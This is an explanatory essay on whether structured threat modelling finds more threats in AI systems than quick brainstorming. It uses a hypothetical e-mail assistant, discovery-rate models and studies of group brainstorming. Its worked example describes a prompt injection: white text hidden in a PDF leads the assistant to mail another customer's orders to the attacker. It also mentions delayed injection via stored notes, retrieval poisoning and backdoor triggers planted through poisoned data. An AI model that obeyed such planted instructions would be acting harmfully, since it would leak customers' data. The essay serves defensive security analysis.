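# Costs and benefits of structured threat modelling against quick brainstorming for AI systems

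## Two ways to look for threats to an AI system

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack or misuse a system, so that its builders can change the design before anyone does. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for automating this work with language models, describes a threat model as a list of the threats to one application, together with countermeasures. Some teams put three or four people in a room for an hour and write down whatever worries them. Others spend days drawing a diagram of the system and going through it part by part. The longer method takes up the time of people who understand security, who are scarce. Whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the extra hours uncover threats that the short session missed, improve the descriptions of threats it had already found, or only repeat them.

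A threat here means a way someone could cause harm to or through a system, described before it happens. For example, a competitor could guess a clerk's password and copy the customer list. The weak password is a vulnerability, a flaw that makes the threat possible. One vulnerability can enable several threats, and one threat may require several vulnerabilities, so the number of threats and the number of vulnerabilities in a system can differ.

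In quick brainstorming, people who know the system informally list what could go wrong, with no prescribed steps, in anywhere from a few minutes to about two hours. They rely on whatever they know and happen to remember that day, and usually produce a page of short phrases. A structured method prescribes the steps, which normally include making a model of the system and answering a fixed set of questions about each part of it. Before they start, the analysts need a description of the architecture, someone able to draw it, and a written set of assumptions. Besides a list of threats, they produce a diagram and answers that record where they looked. If a threat is missing after a brainstorm, it is hard to tell whether the group considered and dismissed it or never thought of it.

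Lightweight methods lie between the two. A team works from a few prompts, cards or scenarios for about an hour or less, and ends with a list of threats and a rough idea of which areas it considered.

### Half an hour on an e-mail assistant

In this hypothetical example, a company runs a language-model assistant that reads customers' e-mail and writes reports for them. The customer is outside the software, as is the account manager, who tells the assistant what the reports should contain. The software has three processes: mail intake extracts the text of messages and attachments, the assistant drafts the report, and the report sender mails it. The system has two data stores, a message archive and the customer records.

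Eight flows of data connect these parts. The customer's e-mail goes to mail intake, which sends it as plain text to the archive. The assistant receives messages from the archive, records from the customer database and instructions from the account manager. It writes notes back to the customer records and passes its draft to the report sender, which mails the finished report to the customer.

Suppose a developer, the account manager and a colleague from customer support spend thirty minutes on the question of what could go wrong. Their whiteboard might read:

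- someone hides instructions in an e-mail
- customer data leaks
- report contains made-up figures
- virus in an attachment
- instructions hidden in a PDF
- stolen account manager password
- fake sender address gets someone else's report
- 10,000 e-mails in a night and we pay for every model call
- hackers

This list is a respectable result for half an hour. The first entry is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it and so makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. People who see the invoices tend to think of problems like the entry about the bill. But the PDF entry repeats the first one in another file format, "hackers" names an attacker but no threat, and "customer data leaks" names a consequence but not how it would happen. Made-up figures need no attacker, so under a strict definition they are a product fault rather than a threat.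 Nobody mentioned the archive or the notes that the assistant writes back to the customer records.

### The same system under STRIDE

STRIDE is the structured method that comes up most often in this literature. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security firm Bishop Fox. The name is an acronym for six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as another person or program), tampering (changing data or code without permission), repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access the system should have refused). Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* breaks the procedure into four steps.

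The analysts begin by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The description of the e-mail assistant above is such a diagram in words. The analysts also write down their assumptions, which later determine whether a threat applies. For the e-mail assistant, three assumptions would matter a good deal: mail intake does not verify senders' identities, the assistant can read every customer's records, and no log links a report to the messages behind it.

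Next they match each element to the categories that apply to its type. The mapping that Scandariato and colleagues used produces 52 element-category pairs for the e-mail assistant, each of which gives a question to answer.

| Element type | Categories to ask about | Elements in the example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | spoofing, repudiation | 2 | 4 |
| Process | all six | 3 | 18 |
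| Data store | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 2 | 6 |
| Data flow | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 8 | 24 |
| Total | | 15 | 52 |

Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service account for 39 of the 52 questions, 13 each, because they are the categories that apply to flows, and flows are numerous. Elevation of privilege gets three, one for each process, and only one of those concerns the assistant. The total also rises quickly with the size of the system. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a small company's real system for turning customer e-mail into market reports. It had 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows, so the same mapping would give 166 questions. They analysed only the processes that use a language model and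 the flows into and out of them.

The third step is elicitation, in which the analysts try to answer each question with a concrete threat. STRIDE supplies checklists for this called threat trees, which branch from a general threat into more specific ones. The reference book has twelve. Some of the 52 questions quickly produce a threat. Someone can spoof the customer with a fake sender address, a threat already on the whiteboard. A customer could tamper with the customer records, where the assistant writes notes, by wording a message so that the assistant stores a false note and reads it back when it writes next month's report. Repudiation is also possible, because a customer who planted an instruction can deny it when no log connects the message with the report.

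Other questions reveal little. Denial of service on the flow from the report sender to the customer means only that "the mail might not arrive", which some analysts will write down and others will skip. The assumptions rule out further branches, such as an attack on the encryption of a connection that is unencrypted. Analysts may also record a threat such as eavesdropping once for all similar flows, which the STRIDE literature calls reduction.

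Last comes documentation. STRIDE prescribes no format, and Scandariato and colleagues had their participants write misuse cases: structured descriptions, much like the use cases in a software specification, of how an attacker proceeds, with a section on the points where a defence could prevent or detect the attack. Their student teams, working on conventional software, spent about as long on this step as on the other three together. The reason for taking the trouble becomes clear from one threat to the e-mail assistant in two forms. The vague form is:

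> Prompt injection could expose customer data.

The specific form is:

> A customer sends a PDF that contains, in white type on a white page, an instruction to add another firm's last five orders to the report. Mail intake saves this text in the archive with the rest of the message. The assistant, which can read every customer's records, follows the instruction, and the report sender mails the orders to the attacker.

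This version names the components, the attacker's steps and the consequence, so a developer can use it to find a fix, which she could hardly do with the vague form. She can see that the assistant should have access only to the records of the customer it is writing to, and that this restriction would protect the other firm's orders even when the injection succeeds.

Nothing in STRIDE guarantees the specific form, though. An analyst can fill a table of 52 cells with "data could leak", and the three people at the whiteboard could have written out the PDF attack in full if they had taken another ten minutes over it. How a team finds threats and how carefully it writes them down are separate matters, and a study that compares a brainstormed list of phrases with a set of finished misuse cases mixes the two. (The two analyses here, being invented, are no evidence on which way finds more.)

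### What AI adds to the search

In a conventional program, the text of an e-mail is data, and the code determines what happens to it. A language model receives both its instructions and the data it works on as text, so anyone who can add text to its input has some chance of directing it. In the diagram of the e-mail assistant, each flow into the assistant can therefore carry instructions as well as data. There are three such flows, and customers can influence the content of two of them, the messages directly and the records through the notes.

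An attack through retrieved text can be delayed. A customer can plant a message in March that stays in the archive until the assistant looks up the customer's history in June, by which time nobody connects the two events. Attackers can also target the search index behind such lookups. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* explains that they can poison what a search returns, and that where several customers share an index, one of them may be able to infer what is in another's documents. The prompt is also a target because it contains instructions and tool descriptions that users are not supposed to see. SC Media reports advice to assume that attackers will read them anyway and to keep passwords elsewhere.

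How much damage an injection can do depends on the model's tools. If a model can only produce text, a successful attack produces bad text. The assistant in the example can also write to a database and trigger an external e-mail. Giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires is usually called "excessive agency".

Training data and model files are easier to miss because they do not appear on the diagram. The company downloaded its model from a supplier, who trained it on data the company has never seen, and someone could have tampered with the data or the model file. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) therefore advise drawing the data collection even when the model comes ready-made (*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*). Including just the supplier (an outside party), the model file (a data store) and two flows, from supplier to file and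 from file to assistant, adds 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 questions, for a total of 63.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning. That seems only partly right. Poisoning is tampering with a data store, and analysts using STRIDE will ask about tampering once the store is on their system diagram. But the six categories don't tell them that poisoned examples can plant a hidden trigger, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged until an attacker uses it. An analyst who doesn't know this will think of tampering as something like deleting files.

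Bishop Fox raises a different difficulty, which is that the mapping assumes each element has one type, while an AI agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. This should matter little, because a process already receives all six categories. But people who read the question "Could someone pose as the assistant?" do not readily think that the assistant itself, using only the permissions it has, could end up working for the wrong person. Bishop Fox recommends treating agents as potential insider threats, which prompts analysts to consider this possibility.

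### Aids made for AI systems

Threat catalogues supply the missing knowledge. The shortest of the well-known ones is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP (2026), an open community that publishes security guidance. It lists, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which systems index text for retrieval), and improper output handling. Two of the doubtful entries on the whiteboard, the invented figures and the runaway bill, fall under misinformation and unbounded consumption. OWASP checked the experts' ranking against thousands of recorded incidents. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025, reordered eight and renamed one,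 so results that researchers scored against the 2025 list can still be interpreted. A lightweight method would be to go through the ten headings once for the whole system, which would take fifty minutes at five minutes a heading.

MITRE ATLAS is far larger. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques against AI systems, with countermeasures. It now has a new release every month. The July 2026 release (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026) groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage from reconnaissance to impact. Each technique's entry describes what an attacker does, names the kinds of system it applies to and gives a maturity label. For example, acquiring a victim's public models and datasets is labelled "realized", while reading its technical blog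 for clues is labelled only "feasible". *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security vendor Expel, listed 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in August 2026. Jedrzejewski and colleagues had counted 58 techniques a year earlier, so an analysis that relied on the catalogue then is already out of date.

Checking all 178 entries against each of the 15 parts of the e-mail assistant would take 2,670 checks, so a catalogue of this size needs a filter. ThreatFinderAI, the tool that von der Assen and colleagues built, filters threats by asset. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets, such as datasets and models. The software looks up each asset in ATLAS and two other catalogues and returns the matching threats, and the user keeps those that apply.

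STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, adapts the older STRIDE method to machine learning. In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' summary, the analyst lists the system's assets across data collection, training and deployment, and works out how each could fail. The analyst then derives threats from the security properties each failure would violate. People match failures to threats by hand, which von der Assen and colleagues consider a weakness.

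MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is meant for AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers, which from the bottom up are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks (the software that plans and calls tools), deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and one another. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies these layers to an agent that monitors a computer network. It places the language model in the bottom layer, the pipelines for traffic statistics in the second, and the interfaces to human operators in the top.

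The analyst splits the system up in this way, goes through a list of typical threats for each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update. The remaining steps are rating the risks, planning countermeasures and monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), out for open review since June 2026, has ten layers instead of the 2025 version's seven.

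### Measuring what an analysis found

To score an analysis, researchers compare it with a reference list, the set of threats that they treat as the right answer. A reported threat that they accept is a true positive (TP), one that they reject is a false positive (FP), and a threat on the reference list that the analysis missed is a false negative (FN). From these come three of the four measures in use here:

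- coverage, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- productivity = TP / hours of work

Specificity, how far a threat names the component, the attacker's steps and the consequence, has no agreed formula. A workable one is the number of valid threats that name all three, divided by the number of valid threats. (In medical statistics the word means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. That has no counterpart here, since there is no finite list of things that are not threats.)

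For the whiteboard, suppose an assessor accepts five of the nine entries: the hidden instructions, the virus, the stolen password, the fake sender address and the runaway bill. Suppose also that a reference list of 20 threats includes all five. Coverage is 5/20, or 25%. Precision is 5/9, or 56%, though deleting the duplicate before counting raises it to 5/8, or 63%. Three people working for half an hour spend 1.5 person-hours, so productivity is 3.3 threats per person-hour, while dividing by the meeting's length instead gives ten per hour. Specificity is close to zero. Scandariato and colleagues calculated productivity for conventional software both with and without the time spent writing threats up, and that choice alone changed the figure by a factor of two.

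Every measure except productivity and specificity depends heavily on the reference list, and even those two need someone to decide which threats are valid. Von der Assen and colleagues say that no "perfect" threat models exist to test against. They tested against a model made by experts and conceded that they could not prove it complete. Jedrzejewski and colleagues also found no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model.

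The reference list can also bias a comparison. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's own threat trees, applied under the stated assumptions and had a realistic description. That is reasonable for a study of STRIDE alone, but in a comparison with brainstorming, the same rule would count a real threat from outside the trees as an error and make STRIDE look better than it is.

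Threat counts depend on conventions that have little to do with security, though they are simple and many people use them. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, student teams drew diagrams of a newspaper publishing system, which is conventional software, with about 14 elements on average. Counting every applicable threat at every element gives an average of 214 threats per diagram. The teams instead used reduction, which counts each kind of threat once, and the threats they found and missed add up to about 60. A method's layout can also multiply entries. MAESTRO lists denial of service under four of its seven layers, so a team that copies all four entries has three more threats than a team that writes "someone could overload any part of this".

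Trivial items also make a list longer, and a systematic pass tends to produce them. An email that might not arrive counts as much as leaked orders. The level of detail affects the count too. "Customer data leaks" is one entry on the whiteboard, but it becomes four when split into a hidden instruction in a PDF, a fake sender address, a stolen password and an eavesdropper on the outgoing mail. Three of those four were already on the whiteboard under other names. Anyone comparing the two totals first has to merge the duplicates and bring both lists to the same level of detail.

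## Theory of how extra search effort finds more threats

Even with duplicates merged, one list of threats may be longer than another only because it took more time to make. A fair comparison needs the number of threats found after one, two and eight hours, and a simple model from probability theory gives these numbers.

Suppose that an analyst comes upon threat *i* at a constant rate of r_i times per hour, whatever else she has already found. The chance that she is still missing it after t hours is exp(−r_i t). The chance that she has it is therefore 1 − exp(−r_i t), and adding these chances over all the threats gives the expected length of her list without duplicates:

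expected number found by time t = Σ [1 − exp(−r_i t)]

A threat with a discovery rate of 1.5 per hour has a 78% chance of being found in the first hour. At a rate of 0.05 per hour, the chance is 5% and the average wait is twenty hours. The total number of threats found therefore rises quickly while easy threats remain, then levels off.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found this shape in a neighbouring task. A usability problem is a fault in an interface that slows or confuses its users, and companies look for such problems by watching test users or by asking evaluators to inspect the product. Their equation counts people instead of hours:

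Found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

N is the number of problems in the interface, i is the number of evaluators or test users, and λ is the chance that any one of them finds an average problem. This is the discovery model with a single rate r for every problem and λ = 1 − exp(−r). When fitted to 11 studies, the curve mostly lay very close to the data. λ was 0.12 for an office suite and 0.48 for an airline information service, with a mean of 0.31. At that mean, one evaluator finds 31% of the problems, two find 52% and five find 84%.

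The weak point of Nielsen and Landauer's model is that it uses a single rate for easy and hard problems. They justified this by noting that two Poisson processes (streams of random events at constant rates) add up to another Poisson process, so both kinds of problem can share a curve. That holds for the total number of finds, including repeats, but not for the number of different problems found, because the easy ones run out first and leave the hard ones. Any advantage of a structured method is probably in finding the hard problems, so a model for threats should use separate rates for easy and hard ones.

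### A worked case

Suppose a system has 30 threats, 10 obvious and 20 hidden, and assume the following rates. In a brainstorm, the team finds each obvious threat at a rate of 1.5 per hour and each hidden threat at 0.05 per hour. With the structured method, the team finds no threats in the first four hours, which it spends on the diagram and the assumptions. It then finds each threat, obvious or hidden, at a rate of 0.3 per hour, because it asks the same questions about every part of the system.

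| Hours spent | Brainstorming | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 13.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| 16 | 21.0 | 29.2 |

The curves cross after about 6.4 hours, but the two lists contain a different mix of threats. After eight hours, the brainstormers have found all 10 obvious threats and 6.6 of the hidden ones. The team using the structured method has found 14 hidden threats but only 7 obvious ones, so it is missing three that almost anyone would have named by the second hour. A team that brainstorms for one hour and uses the structured method for the other seven finds 21.4 threats, slightly more than the structured method finds alone, and it has 8.7 of them after the first hour.

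By the time the curves meet, the brainstormers have found practically every obvious threat, which makes the crossing easy to calculate:

crossing time ≈ (s × S + ln(N/H)) / (s − h)

S is the set-up time, s the structured method's rate, h the rate at which brainstormers find hidden threats, N the number of threats and H the number of hidden ones. With the numbers above this is (0.3 × 4 + ln 1.5) / 0.25, or 6.4 hours. Changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way:

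| Changed assumption | Crossing (hours) |
|---|---|
| Set-up takes 2 hours | 4.0 |
| Set-up takes 8 hours | 11.2 |
| Structured method finds threats at 0.15 per hour | 10.1 |
| Brainstormers find hidden threats at 0.15 per hour | 10.7 |
| 20 threats are obvious and 10 hidden | 9.2 |

A team that already has an up-to-date diagram is in the first row. A team whose members know the published attacks on language models well may be in the fourth row, because they think of threats that other people would need a checklist to find.

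Assuming constant rates favours brainstorming, because people run out of ideas and hardly anyone brainstorms for eight hours. If the team stops after two hours with 11.4 threats, the structured method passes that total at 5.6 hours. The model also favours the structured method by giving all 30 threats a positive rate, which assumes that the method's questions cover every threat.

### When another hour is worth its cost

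A team should go on searching as long as the loss it can expect to avoid in the next hour exceeds what the hour costs. Let L_i be the expected loss avoided by finding threat *i*: the chance of the attack, times the damage, times the chance that the team fixes the weakness and the fix works. If an hour costs c, the condition for continuing at time t is

Σ L_i × r_i × exp(−r_i t) > c

Nielsen and Landauer used the same rule for usability. In one of their examples, an interface has 41 problems, finding one is worth $15,000, each evaluator costs $600 and λ is 0.31. The best number of evaluators is 16, because the sixteenth is expected to find about a twentieth of a new problem, worth roughly $730, while the seventeenth would add about $500. Yet the ratio of benefits to costs peaks at 4.4 evaluators, and they thought it better to test early versions of a design less thoroughly, because designers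 change the interface in response to the first findings and the changes introduce new problems. A team that expects to rebuild its AI system next month has the same reason not to analyse the present version exhaustively.

Suppose an hour of a three-person team's time costs $600 and each threat found is worth $500. In the worked case, the third hour of brainstorming yields 1.27 new threats, worth about $630, and the fourth yields 0.93, worth about $460. The fourth hour is worth less than it costs, so the team should stop after three.

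A team that applied the rule hour by hour, though, would never start a structured method, because the first four hours avoid no loss. The team has to judge set-up and search together. After an hour of brainstorming, four hours of set-up and six of search would cost $6,000 and add 17.7 threats, worth about $8,900. If a threat is worth only $250, the best plan is to search for three hours after the set-up, but the team would still spend $4,200 to find threats worth about $3,150. Whether the method is worth its cost on the same system can therefore differ between companies, depending on how much a threat is worth to each.

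Threats also differ in severity, and stopping early does little harm if the search finds the most severe ones first. This tends to happen with usability problems. Nielsen and Landauer cite one study in which evaluators found severe problems slightly more easily than minor ones, and another in which user tests exposed them much more easily. Severe usability problems are easy to notice because test users get stuck on them. A backdoor in a downloaded model produces no symptoms until someone exploits it, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern for threats.

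### Estimating how many threats remain

To apply the stopping rule, a team needs some idea of how many threats it has yet to find. Biologists have a similar problem with fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate does this with two lists. If two analysts work independently, the share of the second analyst's threats that the first one also found should be close to the share of *all* threats that the first one found. With n₁ threats on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both:

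estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Lists of 12 and 10 threats with 6 in common give an estimate of 20. Together the analysts have 16 different threats, so about 4 are missing. (For two lists of equal length, Nielsen and Landauer's equations reduce to the same formula.)

Independent lists are hard to get, even from people who never speak to each other. Two people who each brainstorm for an hour at the rates of the worked case list an average of 8.74 threats each and have 6.08 in common, nearly all of them obvious. This overlap gives an estimated total of 12.6 threats. Since they have found 11.4 between them, they will conclude that they missed about one, when they missed nearly 19. The underestimate is worse if the analysts took the same course or read the same catalogue. If they instead divide the work, so that one examines the model and the other the servers, their lists barely overlap and the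 estimate is far too high.

A brainstormed list works much better for estimating the total number of threats when paired with a structured one. If the structured method is equally likely to find every threat, its eight-hour list of 20.96 threats should share 6.11 with the one-hour brainstorm's list of 8.74, and 8.74 × 20.96 / 6.11 gives the correct total of 30. Different people have to make the two lists, because anyone who attends both sessions will carry threats from one into the other. The estimate excludes threats that neither method could find.

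The estimate also depends on someone's judgement about which entries describe the same threat. In the example with lists of 12 and 10, an assessor who accepts only four of the six matches raises the estimate from 20 to 30. Using more lists makes the estimate less variable. Nielsen and Landauer's estimates of N had a standard deviation of 21% with four evaluators and 9% with six. But if all six evaluators overlook the same problems, the estimates will vary little and still be too low.

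### Alone or in a group

In the worked case a brainstorm is a single searcher, but in practice several people take turns to speak, which reduces the number of ideas they produce. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists test this claim by comparing real groups with "nominal groups", whose members work separately before the experimenter pools their ideas and removes duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

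They ran four experiments of their own to find the cause. People in a group might leave the work to others, keep quiet for fear of being judged, or lose ideas while someone else is talking, which psychologists call production blocking. In the first experiment, teenagers had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Groups of four came up with 24 ideas on average when they expected to be assessed as a group and 32 when they expected to be assessed as individuals. Four people working alone produced combined totals of 65 and 84 under the same two conditions. Leaving the work to others therefore explained at most a little of the gap. Fear of judgement reduced the output of people working alone, but a large gap remained when it was added to both group and individual sessions.

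To test blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed which of the four was speaking. Students who had to wait until all the lights were off before speaking produced 38 ideas per four people if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Those who could ignore the lights produced 103. Ordinary groups produced 56 ideas, and ordinary individuals produced 106 per four people. The groups talked for only 73% of their time, so they still had time to share more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, and that waiting to speak keeps them from developing new ones.

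Each condition had only three groups of four, but the gap is large and agrees with the earlier experiments. Pooled individuals also produced more good ideas. In the first experiment, average quality was about the same, and with individual assessment the pooled individuals had 13.3 good ideas against 3.0 for the groups. Stroebe and Diehl later reviewed the research and concluded that even the best remedies for blocking only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone.

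The three people at the whiteboard would therefore probably have listed more threats if they had written in silence for ten minutes before anyone spoke. Any study that compares a structured method with brainstorming should also report whether the brainstormers worked alone, since a talking group may be a weak baseline. Structured methods don't solve this problem by themselves, because a team that answers its 52 questions in a meeting also has to take turns speaking.

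How far this carries over to threats is less certain. The participants in these experiments all knew roughly the same amount about unemployment or foreign workers, and nobody needed a fact that only another participant had. But spotting the PDF attack on the e-mail assistant may take two facts known to different people. The colleague from support knows that customers send PDFs, and the developer knows that the assistant can read every customer's records. This is a reason to talk after the silent writing.

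Who is in the group also matters. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson in which groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed that all the others were experienced. They suspect that people thought their own contributions were dispensable. A developer working with three security specialists could easily feel the same, even though she knows the system best.

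### What a diagram leaves out

A structured method is meant to keep a team from overlooking threats, but the team sees only the categories of threat that the method or diagram contains. A fault tree sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing missing branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a tree for a car that fails to start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

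The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a shorter tree that left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full tree assigned a combined 46.8% of failures to those three branches and "all other problems", so anyone who noticed that the shorter tree left them out should have put about 47% under "all other problems". Students who saw the shorter tree put an average of 14.0% there, compared with 7.8% for those who saw the full tree.

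Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, also underestimated what the shortened tree left out. The share they assigned to "other" should have risen from 6.0% to 44.1%, but it rose only to 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics accounted for about 41% of what was missing, compared with 16% for the students, though only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree.

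*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several explanations. The main one was availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch brings none to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to sometimes added to the error.

The participants estimated proportions and were not asked to list the missing causes. The comparison also didn't include people without a tree, who might have done worse. So the experiments are evidence of false confidence, but they leave open whether a diagram makes people find less. False confidence still matters because it affects when a team stops. A team that had answered all 52 questions about the e-mail assistant would have had better reason to feel finished than one with nine phrases on a whiteboard, but it would equally have missed a tampered model, which the first diagram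 left out.

In the discovery model, a threat that a method omits has a discovery rate of zero. Suppose that 10 of the 30 threats lie outside the structured method's questions and the other assumptions stay the same. The structured method's curve then levels off at 20 threats and never catches up with brainstorming. After eight hours, brainstorming has found 16.6 threats and the structured method 14.0. After twelve hours, the totals are 19.0 and 18.2. Catalogues carry the same risk, because a team that works through ten headings will tend to overlook an eleventh kind of threat, as it would a missing branch.

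How a problem is divided into branches also affects judgement. According to the abstract of *Fault trees*, people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. Applying STRIDE to the e-mail assistant produced far more questions about denial of service than about elevation of privilege, and an analyst could easily mistake the number of questions for a measure of danger.

### Shostack's case for structure, and his case against too much of it

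Adam Shostack, a consultant who designed a threat modelling card game and has written widely on the subject, argues for both sides. He makes the case for structure in *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post responding to calls for AI companies to deal with the most important threats first. He fears that the threats a team ranks highest will be the ones that came to mind first. The team may then stop searching once it has a few that look serious, or once fixing those already listed seems likely to use up the budget, and never return to the rest. He recommends separating the question of what can go wrong from the question of what to do about it, and ranking threats only when answering the second.

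Research on availability supports the first part of this. Slovic and colleagues report that people wrongly judged homicide to be a more frequent cause of death than diabetes or stomach cancer. Disease killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicide, yet two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. Shostack sees something similar in research on language models. Academics have written a great deal about model theft, which is a priority for companies that build models but perhaps matters less than a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting.

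The argument is a reason not to stop early or rank by instinct, but a brainstorming team could drop both habits without drawing a diagram. Shostack also concedes that STRIDE may be no better than brainstorming at finding threats specific to language models. He expects more from a risk analysis written for such models, like the Berryville Institute's.

Shostack argues for lighter methods in *Fast, Cheap, Good* (2023) on the grounds that security workers "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough, and that many organisations do no threat modelling at all. For those organisations, the alternative to a quick method is no threat modelling. The worked case shows how strong this argument can be, since eight hours of the structured method on one system yield 21 threats, while one hour of brainstorming on each of eight such systems yields 70. The comparison favours brainstorming less if one of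 the eight systems could do far more damage than the others. Shostack's earlier white paper, *Fast, Cheap and Good* (2021), accordingly treats quick methods partly as a way to find out where a team needs to look more closely. It also accepts that slower methods are worthwhile when a company wants more assurance, or records to show customers and regulators.

Shostack places flaws in a "flaw space" whose two axes are the system knowledge and the security expertise needed to discover them. Discovering that a program can be tricked into loading a file from an attacker's server takes little expertise, while discovering a new attack on a cipher takes a great deal. He then imagines a Flaw Oracle that instantly finds every flaw that the knowledge supplied to it is sufficient to reveal. Gathering knowledge and keeping it current takes a lot of work. If most flaws are "light", meaning that they need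 little system knowledge, little security expertise, or both, then a low-effort method that supplies only a little knowledge will find most of them.

Everything hangs on that "if". Shostack says openly that he specifies no distribution and that flaws might be spread evenly, so it is worth seeing how much the distribution matters. Let both axes run from 0 to 1. Give the developers a system knowledge of 0.8 and a security expertise of 0.3, and give an outside consultant 0.3 and 0.9. The oracle finds a flaw if both of its requirements are met. In the "mostly light" case, half the flaws need less than 0.25 on any one axis, and in the "mostly heavy" case half need more than 0.71. (The share of flaws that need at most x on an axis is √x in the first case, x when they are spread evenly, and x² in the last, and the two axes are independent.)

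| Flaws are | Developers alone | Consultant alone | Both, lists merged | Both, knowledge shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly light | 49% | 52% | 71% | 85% |
| spread evenly | 24% | 27% | 42% | 72% |
| mostly heavy | 6% | 7% | 12% | 52% |

The developers find between 6% and 49% of the flaws, depending on a distribution for which Shostack offers no data. The flaw space is a thought experiment that shows what would have to be true for quick methods to be enough, but not whether it is true.

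The last two columns help explain the purpose of the set-up hours. Merging separate lists works fairly well for light flaws but badly for heavy ones, because one person needs both kinds of knowledge to find a heavy flaw. According to the white paper, consultants ask for diagrams because they lack the "ambient information" that developers already have. Drawing the system gives them that information. This may be the most productive part of the method when the developers lack security knowledge, but much of the drawing is wasted effort when they can supply that knowledge themselves.

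The closest thing to a measurement again comes from usability research. In one of the studies that Nielsen and Landauer analysed, three kinds of evaluator inspected the same telephone banking system. On average, a single non-specialist found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of interface 60%. If nearly all the problems had been light, these figures would have been much closer together. Still, at the fitted λ of 0.21, four non-specialists pooling their findings would reach 61%, slightly more than one specialist who knew the interface.

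## Experiments on threat analysis of conventional software

The discovery rates in the worked case were assumptions. Researchers have measured discovery rates in experiments where people analysed a system with a structured method, recorded their hours and submitted the threats they found for marking. All of these experiments used conventional software, and most compared one structured method with another. Most participants were students, but a few studies recruited professionals, including de Gramatica and colleagues' study of threat catalogues in air traffic management.

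None of the experiments described below had a group that searched for threats without any method. They give a rough idea of what people find with a structured method in a given number of hours, but not of how much the same people would have found by brainstorming.

### Ten student teams with STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years of a course on software design. In the first two years, 41 of them, in ten teams, analysed the newspaper publishing system. They had about 50 pages of documentation, three lectures of two and a half hours, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Course projects counted for about half of the final grade, so the students had good reason to try. The instructors advised them to analyse only the part of the system that mattered to one group of users, but three teams analysed all of it. The standard assumptions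 were that the system had no access control, logging or encryption.

The teams spent an average of 25.1 person-hours and found 21.1 valid threats. They found 1.8 valid threats per hour if only the time spent finding them counts, and 0.9 if the time spent writing them up counts too. Average precision was 0.81, but average coverage was only 0.36. Two of the researchers marked the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. The teams differed a great deal:

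| Team | Elements in diagram | Valid threats | Missed | Invalid | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 96% |
| 6 | 10 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 63% |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 38 | 6 | 37% |
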